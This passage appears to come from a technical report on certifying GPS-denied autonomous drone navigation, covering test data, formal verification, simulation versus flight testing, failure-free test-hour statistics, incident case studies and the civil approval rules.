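**Data coverage.** The developer divides the domain into 4 types of ground, 4 seasons, 3 kinds of light and 2 bands of height, which makes 96 combinations. Spread evenly, 48,000 pictures would give 500 for each. If the team took all 48,000 in one summer, 72 of the combinations would have no pictures, and the total would not show the gap.

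The reference positions need checking too. If the camera's clock runs a tenth of a second behind the satellite receiver's, every label recorded at 12 metres per second is off by 1.2 metres along the direction of flight. The network can learn that error, and a test set with the same fault won't reveal it.

The developer sets the pass mark before training, for example that 99.9 per cent of accepted fixes must be within 10 metres of the true position. The final test uses pictures of places that never appear in the training set. Two pictures taken a second apart show mostly the same field, so splitting them between the two sets would mean testing on ground already used in training.

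EASA also wants a quantified limit on how much worse the network may do on new data. The simplest theoretical limit shows why this is hard:

extra error rate ≤ √(0.35 × bits in the weights ÷ number of independent training pictures)

This leaves out a small term for the confidence level. A network with 1 million weights of 32 bits each has 32 million bits. With 1 million pictures, the formula limits the extra error rate to 333 percentage points, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. Lowering the limit to 1 percentage point would take about 110 billion pictures. Sharper formulas exist, but EASA acknowledges in its guidance that such limits are usually too loose for large networks, according to Christensen and colleagues. In practice the developer relies mainly on tests with new data.

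To test robustness, the team changes the test pictures slightly and measures how far the computed position moves. Brightening a picture by 5 per cent, for example, should hardly move it. Some tests need no reference position. If the developer shifts all the map's coordinates 10 metres east, the computed position should also move 10 metres east. The team also feeds in pictures from outside the domain, such as snow and fog, for which the software should give no fix.

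**Freezing the model.** The developer then freezes the weights, so the network doesn't learn in flight, and records the data, settings and software that produced them. If the team retrains the network to fix a problem over ploughed fields, it may perform worse over hedges. The old test results don't apply to the retrained network.

**Embedding.** The drone's computer is much smaller than the ones used for training, so developers often store the weights with less precision. Rounding weights between −1 and 1 to 256 levels changes each one by up to 0.004. Even this small change can matter, because Sharma's matcher, described earlier, needs at least 20 pairs of points with a confidence of 0.5 or more. If one pair drops from 0.501 to 0.499, a fix with exactly 20 pairs is lost. The developer therefore has to run the same pictures through the original and reduced-precision versions and compare the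 positions. Speed matters as well, because a fix that takes 0.3 seconds to compute is 3.6 metres behind the drone unless the software corrects for the delay. After any later change of processor, the developer has to check again which of these results still apply.

**Monitoring.** A frozen network can perform worse in service because the ground changes. The operator can log how often the matcher produces a fix on each stretch of the route. If the rate falls from 90 to 70 per cent over one group of fields, farmers may have changed the crop, or a new batch of cameras may have a slightly different lens. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues for safety cases that connect each claim to its evidence and assumptions, so that data from service can overturn a claim. In this example, the operator would suspend the claim for those fields and keep the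 rest of the route open.

Counting fixes would not reveal that a network keeps producing them in the wrong place. The operator also has to compare some fixes with an independent position, perhaps on flights where satellite reception is known to be good.

### What formal verification has proved

Tests only sample the possible inputs. Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a network obeys a rule for every input in some region. In a common type of network, each node is off when its total input is negative and on otherwise. Once a solver assumes which nodes are on, it can use simple arithmetic to check whether any input breaks the rule. It then has to repeat the check for the other on–off patterns or prove that they can't occur. A network with 300 such nodes has 2³⁰⁰ patterns, a number with 91 digits. Solvers can rule out most of them in large groups, but the work can still grow exponentially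 with the size of the network.

The best-known aviation case is ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems that includes a version for drones. ACAS X looks up its advice in tables that are too big for current avionics. Even a cut-down drone table takes more than 2 gigabytes, while a recent flight computer has about half a gigabyte of memory. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the tables in less space. A solver called Reluplex checked ten properties of early networks with 300 nodes each. One property was that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and closing, within set ranges of distance and speed.

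Newer methods handle some larger problems, but Christensen and colleagues cite a comparison in which no tool was both complete and able to scale. Proving a list of properties also doesn't rule out wrong advice in situations that the list doesn't cover.

Christensen and colleagues avoid this with what they call a Safety Net. They ran the networks on every situation in a simplified version of the tables and stored the right answer wherever a network was wrong. In flight, the software looks in the stored answers first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there.

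| | Turning advice | Climbing and descending advice |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Hidden layers, at 100 nodes each | 3 | 5 |
| Numbers set by training, per network | About 21,000 | About 42,000 |
| Situations checked, in total | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Situations where the network was right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory, with stored answers | 4.8 MB | 223 MB |

With the stored answers, the system matches the table every time. The networks alone would have given wrong advice in about 7,500 situations in the first column and 810,000 in the second.

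That guarantee applies only to the listed situations. Real encounters fall between them, and the software rounds each one to the nearest listed situation. If the listed directions to the other aircraft are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can be off by up to 4.5 degrees, or about 240 metres sideways at 3 kilometres. An earlier Safety Net by another team proved agreement across continuous regions, but only for one moment in the encounter and one fixed speed for each aircraft. The newer turning system also fixes both speeds. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full drone system would have about 1.2 billion situations for each network, compared with about 54,000 in theirs. Their system also assumes that every aircraft broadcasts its position, so a jammed or false broadcast would lead it to give advice for a situation that differs from the real one.

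Nobody can build a Safety Net for an image matcher, because there are too many possible inputs and no table of right answers to compare the matcher's outputs with. Sharma's search square is 300 pixels wide. The number of possible grey pictures of that size, with 256 shades per pixel, has more than 216,000 digits. A solver could prove, for instance, that no brightness change below 2 per cent in one picture moves the position by more than a metre. That would be a useful robustness result, but it would apply only to that picture and small changes to it.

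### Approve the network, or confine it?

Some engineers and regulators would approve a learned component mainly on evidence of how well it performs. Nobody knows how to write rules for finding a position in a photograph, so requiring traceable rules would exclude learned components from this task altogether. The FAA has told industry which measurements it expects for a finished network. Bezzecchi and colleagues list the network's precision, behaviour inside and outside its domain, expected error, confidence in its output, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data cover the domain.

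This approach has produced one agreement, in which the FAA accepted a method for showing that a small network built by Collins Aerospace, an avionics maker, complies with the rules. The network suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot. The project was at level D, and the pilot could ignore a bad suggestion. The agreement shows that a regulator can agree on what evidence to look for, but an assessor can learn much less from it about a network that steers an aircraft with no operator connected. Tests alone also can't realistically show that a network meets a very strict target.

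The alternative is to accept that the network may be wrong and run it under a verified monitor, as in run-time assurance. Aviation's system guidelines can allow a lower assurance level for a part if an independent part guards against its failure, so a level C network might be acceptable under a level A monitor.

Confinement works better for some learned components than for others. Simple software can check whether a path from a learned route planner stays inside the fence, but it cannot check whether a position from an image matcher is right without another source to compare it with. The monitor for a matcher therefore depends on other sensors and maps, and the safety case needs evidence for those too.

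For a navigation network, the two approaches are therefore more useful together. The example drone is allowed to stray undetected once in 100,000 hours. If an independent monitor misses one bad fix in 1,000, the matcher can be allowed one dangerous fix in 100 hours, which is one in 360,000 if it produces a fix every second. A developer can realistically test for that rate. But the monitor's miss rate has to hold in the places where the matcher fails, and a monitor that relies on a second camera-based matcher may miss more bad fixes over look-alike fields.

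## Testing in simulation and in flight

The image matcher in the last example is acceptable if it makes no more than one dangerous fix in 100 hours, and about 300 hours of testing without such a fix would support the claim that it meets this limit. The developer can collect those hours from recordings, in a simulator or in the air, but an hour from some of these sources is stronger evidence than an hour from others.

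| Stage | What is real | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded data | The sensor data | Any effect of the software on the flight |
| Closed-loop simulation | The software | Real sensors, air and flight computers |
| Hardware in the loop | The software and the flight computers | Real sensors and air |
| Flight with a safety pilot | The whole aircraft | How the flight would have ended without the pilot |
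| Flight with nobody able to intervene | The whole operation | Conditions that are too rare to meet in the test period |

### Replay and the errors it hides

In replay, the team feeds recorded camera, lidar and inertial data to the software and compares the output with a reference position. Each run uses identical data, so the team can easily compare two versions of the software. The team can also delete a picture or insert a false satellite position. Replay is a strong test of functions that only report something, such as whether the drone has landed.

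Replay is a weaker test of navigation, because the recorded aircraft doesn't respond to the software. Suppose the recording comes from a flight along the centre line of the corridor. The matcher's error is 2 metres on the line and grows by 0.9 metres for every metre the drone is off it, perhaps because all the training pictures came from flights along the line. In replay, the error is always 2 metres, because the recorded aircraft stays on the line.

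When the same matcher steers the drone, the autopilot moves 2 metres sideways to cancel an error that it takes for a real offset. The drone is now over less familiar ground, where the matcher is wrong by 3.8 metres, so the autopilot moves it further. It settles where its distance from the line equals the matcher's error:

offset = 2 + 0.9 × offset, which gives an offset of 20 metres

That is twice the corridor's limit on position error, though the same software showed an error of only a fifth of that limit in replay. If the error grew by a full metre for each metre off the line, the drone would never settle. Replaying Ingenuity's flights over hills would similarly have shown a false turn in the estimate, but not the veer that followed when the helicopter tried to correct it.

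### Closed-loop simulation

In closed-loop simulation, the software's commands move a simulated aircraft, and the simulator generates new sensor data from wherever the aircraft ends up. This can reveal the 20-metre offset, as long as the simulated ground causes the same matching errors as the real ground. The team can also crash the simulated drone thousands of times without damaging a real one.

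Simulations can leave out a lot. *Implementation and Software-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Trans-Domain Digital Twin Architecture* (2026) reports simulated tests of guidance without satellite navigation for a drone that takes off vertically and then flies like an aeroplane. The simulation had no full model of gusts and turbulence, and its virtual sensors did not fully reproduce the effects of vibration, temperature or electromagnetic interference. The tests did not cover stalls or the switch between hovering and forward flight. The inertial sensors had some noise, but simulated gyroscope drift was turned off. The missing drift matters most for a drone without satellite navigation, because even a small gyroscope error soon grows into a large position error. The paper lists these gaps, so an assessor can see what the flight tests still have to cover.

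Learned components tend to lose the most performance when moved from simulation to real flight, because they can come to depend on details that exist only in the simulator. *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (2026), a review of drones that follow spoken or written instructions, reports that the transfer to real aircraft often fails because of differences in camera images, aircraft motion and the complexity of the surroundings. In *LiDAR-based drone navigation with reinforcement learning* (2023), researchers trained a drone to avoid trees in a simulator that represented them as simple geometric shapes. In a real forest chosen to resemble the simulation as closely as possible, the drone avoided every tree on only 13 of 25 flights.

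### Real computers and real flights

Hardware-in-the-loop testing runs the software on the drone's own computers while a simulator supplies the sensor data, which can show whether those computers run it fast enough. *The Role of Compute in Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (2019) describes a platform with a real flight controller, a second onboard computer for vision and planning, scenes from a game engine, and a physics model that runs at 1,000 steps a second.

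Skydio's *X10D Enabling Blackout Mode In Flight May Cause Emergency Landing or Crash* (2026) warned operators that switching on Blackout Mode in flight could briefly interrupt the drone's processing. The drone could then wrongly treat a critical system as unavailable and make an emergency landing or crash. A simulation on a fast desktop computer could easily miss such an interruption. A test with the drone's real computer has a much better chance of catching it, provided the test includes switching on the mode in mid-flight.

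Some faults appear only in real flight. *HIFuzz* (2023) describes a take-off bug that affected its developers' own drone system for months. It appeared in about one real take-off in seven and never in the simulator. A bug that common has a 79 per cent chance of appearing at least once in ten real take-offs, but it will never appear in a simulator that does not reproduce its cause.

Flight tests with a safety pilot add real wind, vibration and sensors, but when the pilot intervenes, the team can't see what the drone would have done next. It is safest to count each intervention as a failure unless the team can show that the drone would have recovered by itself.

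The pilot's equipment can also cause an accident. On 25 March 2025 a 39-kilogram Phoenix Wings Orca was flying itself towards a landing site beside a hospital in Coventry, England. A safety pilot at the site had a controller that could cut the drone's motors, and its switch was still set to "disarm". When the drone came within range, its motors stopped at a height of 60 metres. Disarming also disables the parachute, so the drone fell uncontrolled into woodland open to the public. Nobody was hurt.

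The manufacturer had foreseen this situation and designed the drone to ignore a disarm signal until the controller had first switched to "arm". According to the AAIB's *PW Orca* (2025), a software update in November 2024 added a filter to remove glitches from the controller's signal, which accidentally stopped this protection from working. The manufacturer had not retested that situation before releasing the update. The Orca flew in eight countries, but only this operator used a safety pilot. Its test flights therefore had both a protection and a hazard that unsupervised flights would not have.

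The last stage of testing needs an empty range, where the team can also create hazards on purpose. In February 2025, Amazon placed a cart in the delivery area at its Oregon range and flew a second drone above one of its MK30 delivery drones to test how the MK30 would land when something went wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) classifies the result as a collision with terrain or an object. The MK30 was substantially damaged, but nobody was injured, and the damage was acceptable because the problem was found at the range rather than at a customer's home.

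### How a simulator earns credibility

A simulator may predict braking well and sensor errors badly, so the developer has to compare it with real flights for each claim that relies on it. For the corridor drone, the team could write down a predicted stopping distance of 24 metres and a tolerance of 2 metres, then make 20 real stops in various winds. If the real drone needs 30 metres, the team has to correct the model and check it against new flights, because a model adjusted to fit the first 20 stops will match them even if it is wrong.

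*Coupled Requirements-driven Testing of CPS* (2024) proposes measuring the gap between simulation and flight by correlating the records of simulated and real flights. Correlation helps to spot behaviour that differs, but it can miss a consistent error. If the real drone always needs 25 per cent more distance to stop than the simulated one, the two sets of distances correlate perfectly. Yet a drone that stops within 24 metres in simulation would need 30 metres in flight, overshooting a 24-metre contingency volume by 6 metres. The comparison therefore also needs to include the difference in metres.

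*Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) used faults to make the comparison. Its tool, SaFUZZ, searches for failures by fuzzing, or giving software many unusual inputs. It focuses on changes between flight modes and checks each response against the changes the design permits. Some of the faults it found had gone undetected through months of development and testing.

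The researchers then tried to reproduce six of the simulated faults on real drones, and four appeared. The other two, which involved the geofence and failsafe behaviour, came from differences between the simulator and reality. These results are good support for using the simulator to look for bugs, but poor support for using it to show that a drone will stay inside its boundary when nobody can intervene, because that depends on the functions where the simulator was wrong. The study also started from faults found in simulation, so it doesn't show how many real faults the simulator misses.

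### How many hours without a failure

Suppose a drone fails at a constant rate of r per hour. The probability that it flies T hours without failing is e^(−rT). To support a claim that the rate is below r, the test has to be long enough that a drone with a rate of r would probably have failed during it. At 95 per cent confidence, the chance of passing by luck must be no more than 5 per cent:

e^(−rT) ≤ 0.05, so rT ≥ 3.0, so T ≥ 3/r

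The table applies this rule to figures from the earlier safety targets.

| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 100 drones flying 10 hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 3 days |
| 1 in 100,000 hours (undetected strays) | 300,000 | 300 days |
| 1 in 10 million hours (collisions where pilots watch for each other) | 30 million | 82 years |
| 1 in 1 billion hours (collisions in mainly controlled airspace) | 3 billion | 8,200 years |

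A single failure raises the requirement from 3/r to about 4.7/r. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that the 95 per cent means a system worse than the claimed rate would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. The figure is easy to misread as a 95 per cent chance that this particular system is good enough.

Regulators already use the rule. The UK CAA's *GM1 Article 11 Annex E. Functional test based (FTB) methodology* requires 30 failure-free hours for SAIL 1, 300 for SAIL 2, 3,000 for SAIL 3 and 30,000 for SAIL 4. EASA's *Functional Test Based Means of Compliance with SC Light-UAS* (2022) also gives 3,000 hours for SAIL 3.

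Those 3,000 hours support a rate of one loss of control in 1,000 hours, which is a thousand times the target rate for deaths on the ground. Whether that is good enough depends on how often a loss of control kills somebody. A comment published in an EASA response document gives the expected figure as one death per 1,000 losses of control at SAIL III, and one per 10 at SAIL V. The example drone, which strays undetected once in 1,000 hours, doesn't fit the SAIL III figure because it strikes one person for every 20 strays into the town. It could pass the 3,000-hour test only by luck, and passing wouldn't show that its rate is better than one in 1,000 hours.

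Some test programmes are far too short to demonstrate a low failure rate by themselves. For certain aircraft that take off vertically, EASA calls for at least 150 hours of function and reliability flights, plus another 150 if the aircraft has new technology with safety-critical functions. With EASA's agreement, the applicant may run the extra hours on a test bench. Flying 150 hours without a failure only supports a claim that the failure rate is no higher than one in 50 hours, so the rest of the assurance has to come from evidence about the design.

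### Butler and Finelli's argument

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, makes the classic case that no practical amount of testing can establish the reliability of such software. It considers a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, or one every 10 billion hours on average. With 10 copies running continuously, the first failure would take about 114,000 years to appear, and with 10,000 copies it would still take 114 years.

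They then consider two ways around the problem. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In an experiment they cite, a program's failure probability fell from 98 per cent per input to less than 0.1 per cent as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued in a straight line on a logarithmic scale, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 bugs had been removed, but finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

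Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and use the majority output. If three versions each fail once in a million runs and fail independently, two of them fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers make similar mistakes on the same difficult inputs. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Testing can expose such strong dependence, but not the weak dependence that matters at extreme reliability. For example, if three versions each fail once in 10,000 hours and two of them fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing will most likely show no joint failure. An engineer who assumed independence would then claim a failure rate more than 300 times lower than the true one.

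Cheap computing lets a company run 10,000 simulations at ten times real speed and collect 30 million simulated flight hours in less than two weeks. Those hours support a failure rate only for the simulated world, where the take-off bug described in *HIFuzz* never occurs, so real flight hours are still needed.

Butler and Finelli apply the argument only to rates below one failure in 10 million hours, and call rates between that and one in 1,000 "moderate". The example drone's target of one undetected stray in 100,000 hours is moderate, and measuring it directly takes 300,000 hours, which is expensive but possible for a large fleet. The target for collisions is at the edge of the range they consider unmeasurable, or well inside that range in controlled airspace.

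### Ways to need fewer hours

Conservative Bayesian inference combines test hours with what engineers had reason to believe before testing. Ordinary Bayesian methods require a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can honestly supply. The conservative version requires only a partial statement of belief about the failure rate and assumes the worst case consistent with it.

Suppose the engineers are 80 per cent confident before testing that the drone strays undetected less than once in a million hours, ten times better than its target. The least favourable reading is an 80 per cent chance that the rate is exactly one in a million and a 20 per cent chance that it is just worse than one in 100,000. After T hours without a failure:

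confidence that the target is met = 0.8e^(−T/1,000,000) ÷ (0.8e^(−T/1,000,000) + 0.2e^(−T/100,000))

This reaches 95 per cent confidence after about 173,000 hours, compared with 300,000 under the zero-failure rule. With 90 per cent prior confidence it takes 83,000 hours. With 50 per cent it takes 327,000, which is more than the zero-failure rule requires.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that high prior confidence could reduce the testing that autonomous vehicles need to a feasible amount. The difficulty is justifying that confidence. For a simple monitor, it might come from a formal proof or from years of service in similar aircraft. For a trained image matcher, 90 per cent confidence in a rate of one in a million hours would be little more than a guess. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) notes that driving software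 can't be expected to be free of faults because it relies on machine learning, and the same surely applies to the matcher. The paper also accounts for similarity between tests, which matters because a thousand June flights over one farm are much weaker evidence than a thousand flights spread across the domain.

A developer can also build evidence in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which each period of safe operation supports a prediction about the next one. A drone operator might start over empty farmland and move towards villages as flight hours accumulate. This limits the harm from an early mistake but doesn't reduce the total flight hours that a strict safety target requires.

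**Testing rare hazards on purpose.** The rate of failures from a hazard is how often the drone meets it multiplied by the probability that the drone then fails. If the drone meets a slow spoof over look-alike fields once in 1,000 hours, it can fail in one encounter out of 100 and still stray only once in 100,000 hours. To support the claim that it fails no more often than that, the team needs about 300 staged encounters without a failure, which take 25 hours at five minutes each.

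This greatly reduces the testing needed, and developers should use the method wherever they know the hazard. It fails when the condition is more common than assumed, when the staged version is too easy, or when the drone fails in conditions that nobody thought dangerous. Skydio's *OSB Number* (2025) describes an example of the third problem in its X10 drones. In about one flight in 55,600, under normal operating conditions, the flight control system stopped responding and the motors lost power. Pilots had no warning and could not recover the aircraft. A test programme would need about 167,000 ordinary flights for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure at least once. In April 2026, almost a year after the notice, Skydio released an update that it expected to reduce the risk, but it was still looking for the root cause.

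The developer can instead test the navigation and the monitor separately. If 3,000 hours of testing show that the navigation goes wrong no more than once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor catches all of 300 navigation faults, which supports a miss rate of no more than one in 100, then together the results support a claim that the drone strays undetected no more than once in 100,000 hours. Each result has 95 per cent confidence, so the combined claim has at least 90 per cent.

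Multiplying the two rates assumes that the monitor catches real faults at least as well as it caught those in the test. Butler and Finelli's objection applies directly if both parts are programs that interpret the same pictures. It has less force against barriers that work in physically different ways, such as a navigation program and a timer with its own clock. Butler and Finelli accept that physical breakdowns in electrically separate hardware can reasonably be treated as independent.

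Together, these methods could plausibly support the example drone's target for strays, but none provides direct evidence of a failure rate of one in 10 million hours or lower.

### The Navy's ship landings

On 14 October 2026 the US Navy announced that a drone had flown missions and landed on a ship without GPS or pilot control. Seapower Magazine published the Navy's release as *Navy Flies Drones Without GPS, Lands Autonomously on Moving Ships* (2026). The drone uses its camera to recognise the ship's shape and steer towards it, while the software predicts how the deck will rise and fall.

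| An assessor's question | What the Navy published |
|---|---|
| How many flights and landings? | No number |
| Indoors or at sea? | The text describes recoveries on a pitching vessel at sea; the photograph shows an indoor test over a scale model |
| Which conditions? | No sea state, wind, light or ship's speed |
| Was GPS jammed, spoofed or switched off? | Not specified |
| Could anybody intervene? | "Without pilot control", with no mention of a safety pilot |
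| What failed? | No failures or missed approaches |

The photograph doesn't contradict the claim because, according to its caption, engineers use the indoor facility to check the software before sea trials. The release is reasonable evidence that a drone has landed on a moving vessel using only onboard sensors, which is difficult, but it gives no basis for estimating a success rate. Even ten successful landings in ten attempts would support only the claim that fewer than about 26 per cent of landings fail.

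Landing on a ship also tests navigation relative to the deck. Once the ship is in view, an error in the drone's map position no longer matters. Finding the ship after a long flight over featureless water is a separate problem, and the release gives no distance or position error for it. The Navy considers the software ready for operational testing and plans to move it to larger aircraft. An assessor would first want a complete list of attempts, as in the SPRIN-D contest, where the organisers set the course and the teams' failures are on record. A larger aircraft has different momentum and responds differently to the wind off a ship, so its landings would need their own tests.

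### The MK30 crashes and the value of old test hours

On 16 December 2024 two Amazon MK30 drones crashed at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. The first was 66 metres above the ground and preparing to land when it cut power to all six propellers. Four minutes later the second did the same at 56 metres. These details are from Bloomberg's account, carried in Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025).

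RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the National Transportation Safety Board's finding that "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update" led to the loss of power in one of the crashes. DroneDJ (2025) reports that the board also told the New York Post that the drones had wrongly registered a touchdown.

The sources agree on the update and the wrong altitude but differ on the trigger. Bloomberg, citing NTSB documents, reported that the update had made the lidar sensors more likely to give false readings in rain. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* points out that the NTSB's final report records no rain in the area that day. If something else caused the false reading, extra tests in rain would be of little use.

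Bloomberg also reported that the previous model, the MK27, had two metal switches underneath that closed when it touched the ground. Its software accepted a landing only when two of its three sensors agreed. Amazon removed the switches from the MK30. The company called the report misleading and said it had found other ways to replicate the switches' function, and had used several sensor inputs so that one bad lidar reading could not cause an accident. The switches would at least have worked independently of the lidar. A check against the drone's recent height could also help, because even a falling object needs 3.7 seconds to reach the ground from 66 metres. The check would reject a sudden reading of zero, but not a reading that fell to zero gradually.

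Suppose the fleet had flown 30,000 hours on the old software without a false touchdown. That would support a rate below one in 10,000 hours. After the update, those hours would still be evidence about the motors and the airframe, but not about false touchdowns, because the software that decides whether a drone has landed had changed. The second crash also shows that having many drones adds little safety here, since every drone with the update has the same fault.

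Britain's guidance on test hours requires the designer to confirm that any change in configuration leaves the tests valid. This helps only if the designer knows what the change affects. The Orca's manufacturer made a small change to remove glitches from a radio signal and unknowingly disabled a protection. Bayesian methods face the same difficulty. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* cites work by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues that carries evidence across a software change by assuming the change is an improvement, an assumption that would have been false for the MK30 and Orca updates.

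Frequent updates therefore limit the evidence a developer can gather from flight hours. A fleet of 100 drones, each flying ten hours a day, collects 30,000 hours in a month. If the navigation software changes every month, no version flies enough hours to show a failure rate below one in 10,000 hours, and wartime updates may come much faster. The developer can recover part of the old evidence by replaying recorded landings through the new software and repeating every scenario that an existing protection covers. The first flights of a new version still need an empty site. CHIRP (2025), a British aviation safety reporting programme, published a report of a drone that took off from White Waltham Airfield to validate a flight-control update, veered left and hit two parked aircraft.

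## Getting civil approval for flight without a pilot

An aviation authority decides whether a developer's evidence is good enough to let the aircraft fly. Authorities have approved an air taxi with no pilot on board, a system that lands an aircraft when its pilot passes out, and delivery drones that fly far beyond their operators' sight. All navigate by satellite (GNSS), and in routine service somebody can still intervene.

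### What authorities have approved so far

| System | What the authority approved | Who can intervene | Role of GNSS | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHang EH216-S, a two-seat air taxi | China approved the design in 2023 and commercial passenger flights by two operators in 2025 | Staff at a ground control centre | Normal navigation on preset routes | Special certification conditions; the company's count of about 40,000 trial flights |
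| Garmin Autoland, for crewed aircraft | US and European authorities approved emergency landings when the pilot cannot fly | The pilot, if conscious; otherwise nobody | Guides the aircraft to the runway | One recorded emergency landing |
| Zipline delivery drones | The US granted an air carrier certificate in 2022 | Remote pilots, each overseeing several drones | Main source of position | The company's count of over 100 million miles by 2025, with no serious injuries |
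| Wing delivery drones | The US granted an air carrier certificate in 2019 | Remote pilots, each overseeing several drones | Main source of position, with a camera as backup | The company's count of over 400,000 deliveries by 2025; a power-line collision in 2022 |

The EH216-S carries paying passengers with no pilot on board, but it is a weaker precedent for flight without an operator than it appears. The special conditions that China's aviation authority wrote for it cover the data link and the ground control station, so the approved design includes people who can intervene. EHang calls the aircraft pilotless, but it is remotely piloted under the European definition.

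EHang's trial flights are also weaker evidence than their number suggests. Even if all 40,000 had lasted the aircraft's full endurance of about 25 minutes, they would total fewer than 17,000 hours. That many hours with no failures would support a failure rate no lower than about one in 5,600 hours, which is far too high for carrying the public. The approval therefore has to depend mainly on evidence about the design, and little of that is public.

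### Autoland's one real emergency

Garmin's Autoland comes closest to unsupervised flight, because it has to work when everyone on board is unconscious. It can choose an airport, talk to air traffic control and land (Ryan, 2026, *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*). The system was first certified in 2020 and is now available on more than 15 aircraft models (Walsh, 2026, *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*).

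Garmin Autoland's first real use came on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air B200 lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet. Autoland switched itself on and landed the aircraft near Denver without injuries. FLYING Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test* reports that the two pilots were conscious and chose to monitor the system rather than disengage it. They could have taken over at any time, so the flight was still supervised.

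Garmin Autoland's first real-world activation was still the only one recorded by October 2026, according to *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026). One success in one attempt supports only the claim that the system fails less than 95 per cent of the time, so almost all the assurance has to come from design evidence and certification tests. The number of aircraft fitted with Autoland adds no assurance, because the system never takes over on most of them.

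An emergency system is also easier to justify than a drone that flies unsupervised every day. If the only pilot is unconscious, the alternative is almost certainly a crash, so a system that failed one time in ten would still save nine aircraft out of ten. The same failure rate would be intolerable on routine deliveries. A developer can't use Autoland's approval as a precedent without showing that the alternative to flying the drone is as bad as a near-certain crash, and a delivery drone can usually stay on the ground.

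### What the delivery fleets' totals support

Zipline's far larger record of 100 million miles amounts to about 1.7 million flight hours at an average of 60 miles per hour. If nobody died in that time, the zero-failure rule described earlier supports a death rate below one in about 560,000 flight hours. This is close to but does not meet the target of one in a million hours for people on the ground.

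The calculation treats all those hours as equivalent, although they cover several countries and many software versions. Much of Zipline's early flying was over rural Rwanda and Ghana, where a falling drone is less likely to hit anyone than over a Texas suburb. An authority would need the hours broken down by population density and software version before using them to assess a new route.

A count of injuries also leaves out most of the failures an assessor wants to know about. The MK30 crashes described earlier hurt nobody, and neither did a Wing drone that came down on power lines in Queensland in 2022 and cut electricity to about 2,000 homes. An assessor also needs the number of forced landings, parachute deployments and departures from the planned route.

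### The American rule for flight beyond sight

American operators currently need a waiver or exemption to fly a drone beyond visual line of sight. The FAA proposed a general rule, Part 108, on 7 August 2025, and Congress had required a final version within 16 months of the proposal. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that a White House office had been reviewing the final text since 10 July 2026. *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA missed the 7 December deadline and that the text was still under review the next day. The final rule may differ from the proposal.

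Under the proposal, drones of up to 1,320 pounds could fly at or below 400 feet over an area the FAA has approved for the operator. Lower-risk operations would need a permit, which for package delivery would cover up to 100 drones of no more than 55 pounds each (Nilsson, 2025, *The BVLOS Rulemaking*). Larger or riskier operations would need a certificate, which would require a more thorough FAA review and a formal safety management system. Neither route would allow drones to carry people (DLA Piper, 2025, *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework*), so the FAA could not use Part 108 to approve an aircraft like the EH216-S.

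Manufacturers would test the drones against industry standards that the FAA accepts, without needing a traditional airworthiness certificate. This makes approval faster, but how much the tests prove about navigation depends on whether the standards require tests for false satellite signals as well as missing ones.

No one overseeing the flight would need a pilot's certificate either. DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025) quotes the FAA's reasoning that such certification doesn't suit the increasingly autonomous aircraft it expects. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, operators with an operating certificate would still need "flight coordinators" to oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary. All operators would also have to ensure adequate communications coverage and have a procedure for lost contact. The proposal therefore treats flight without a link as an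 emergency rather than a normal way to operate.

The fact sheet also lists a duty for manufacturers to protect drones from intentional electronic interference. This is the part of the proposal most relevant to GPS-denied flight, but it doesn't specify what a drone should do when protection fails. A drone that landed as soon as it detected jamming might meet this duty. The corridor drone has to keep flying under jamming, so its developer would still need separate evidence for the replacement navigation.

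Jamming could also weaken the proposed system for avoiding other aircraft. Drones would have to give way to every crewed aircraft that broadcasts its position. An aircraft that doesn't broadcast would generally have to give way to the drone, except near airports, in the busy airspace around large airports, and over the most densely populated areas. A pilot may struggle to see a small drone in time to give way.

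These broadcasts normally rely on GNSS, so they are unreliable under jamming. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) explains that drones in the busiest airspace would need equipment to detect aircraft that don't broadcast. Elsewhere, a drone might have no other way to detect an aircraft whose broadcast has failed. This is why Adams, in *Why GPS-Only Solutions Are Not Enough*, argues for independent surveillance. The article is an opinion piece, but the dependence it describes is real, and an unsupervised drone has nobody to notice a blank traffic display.

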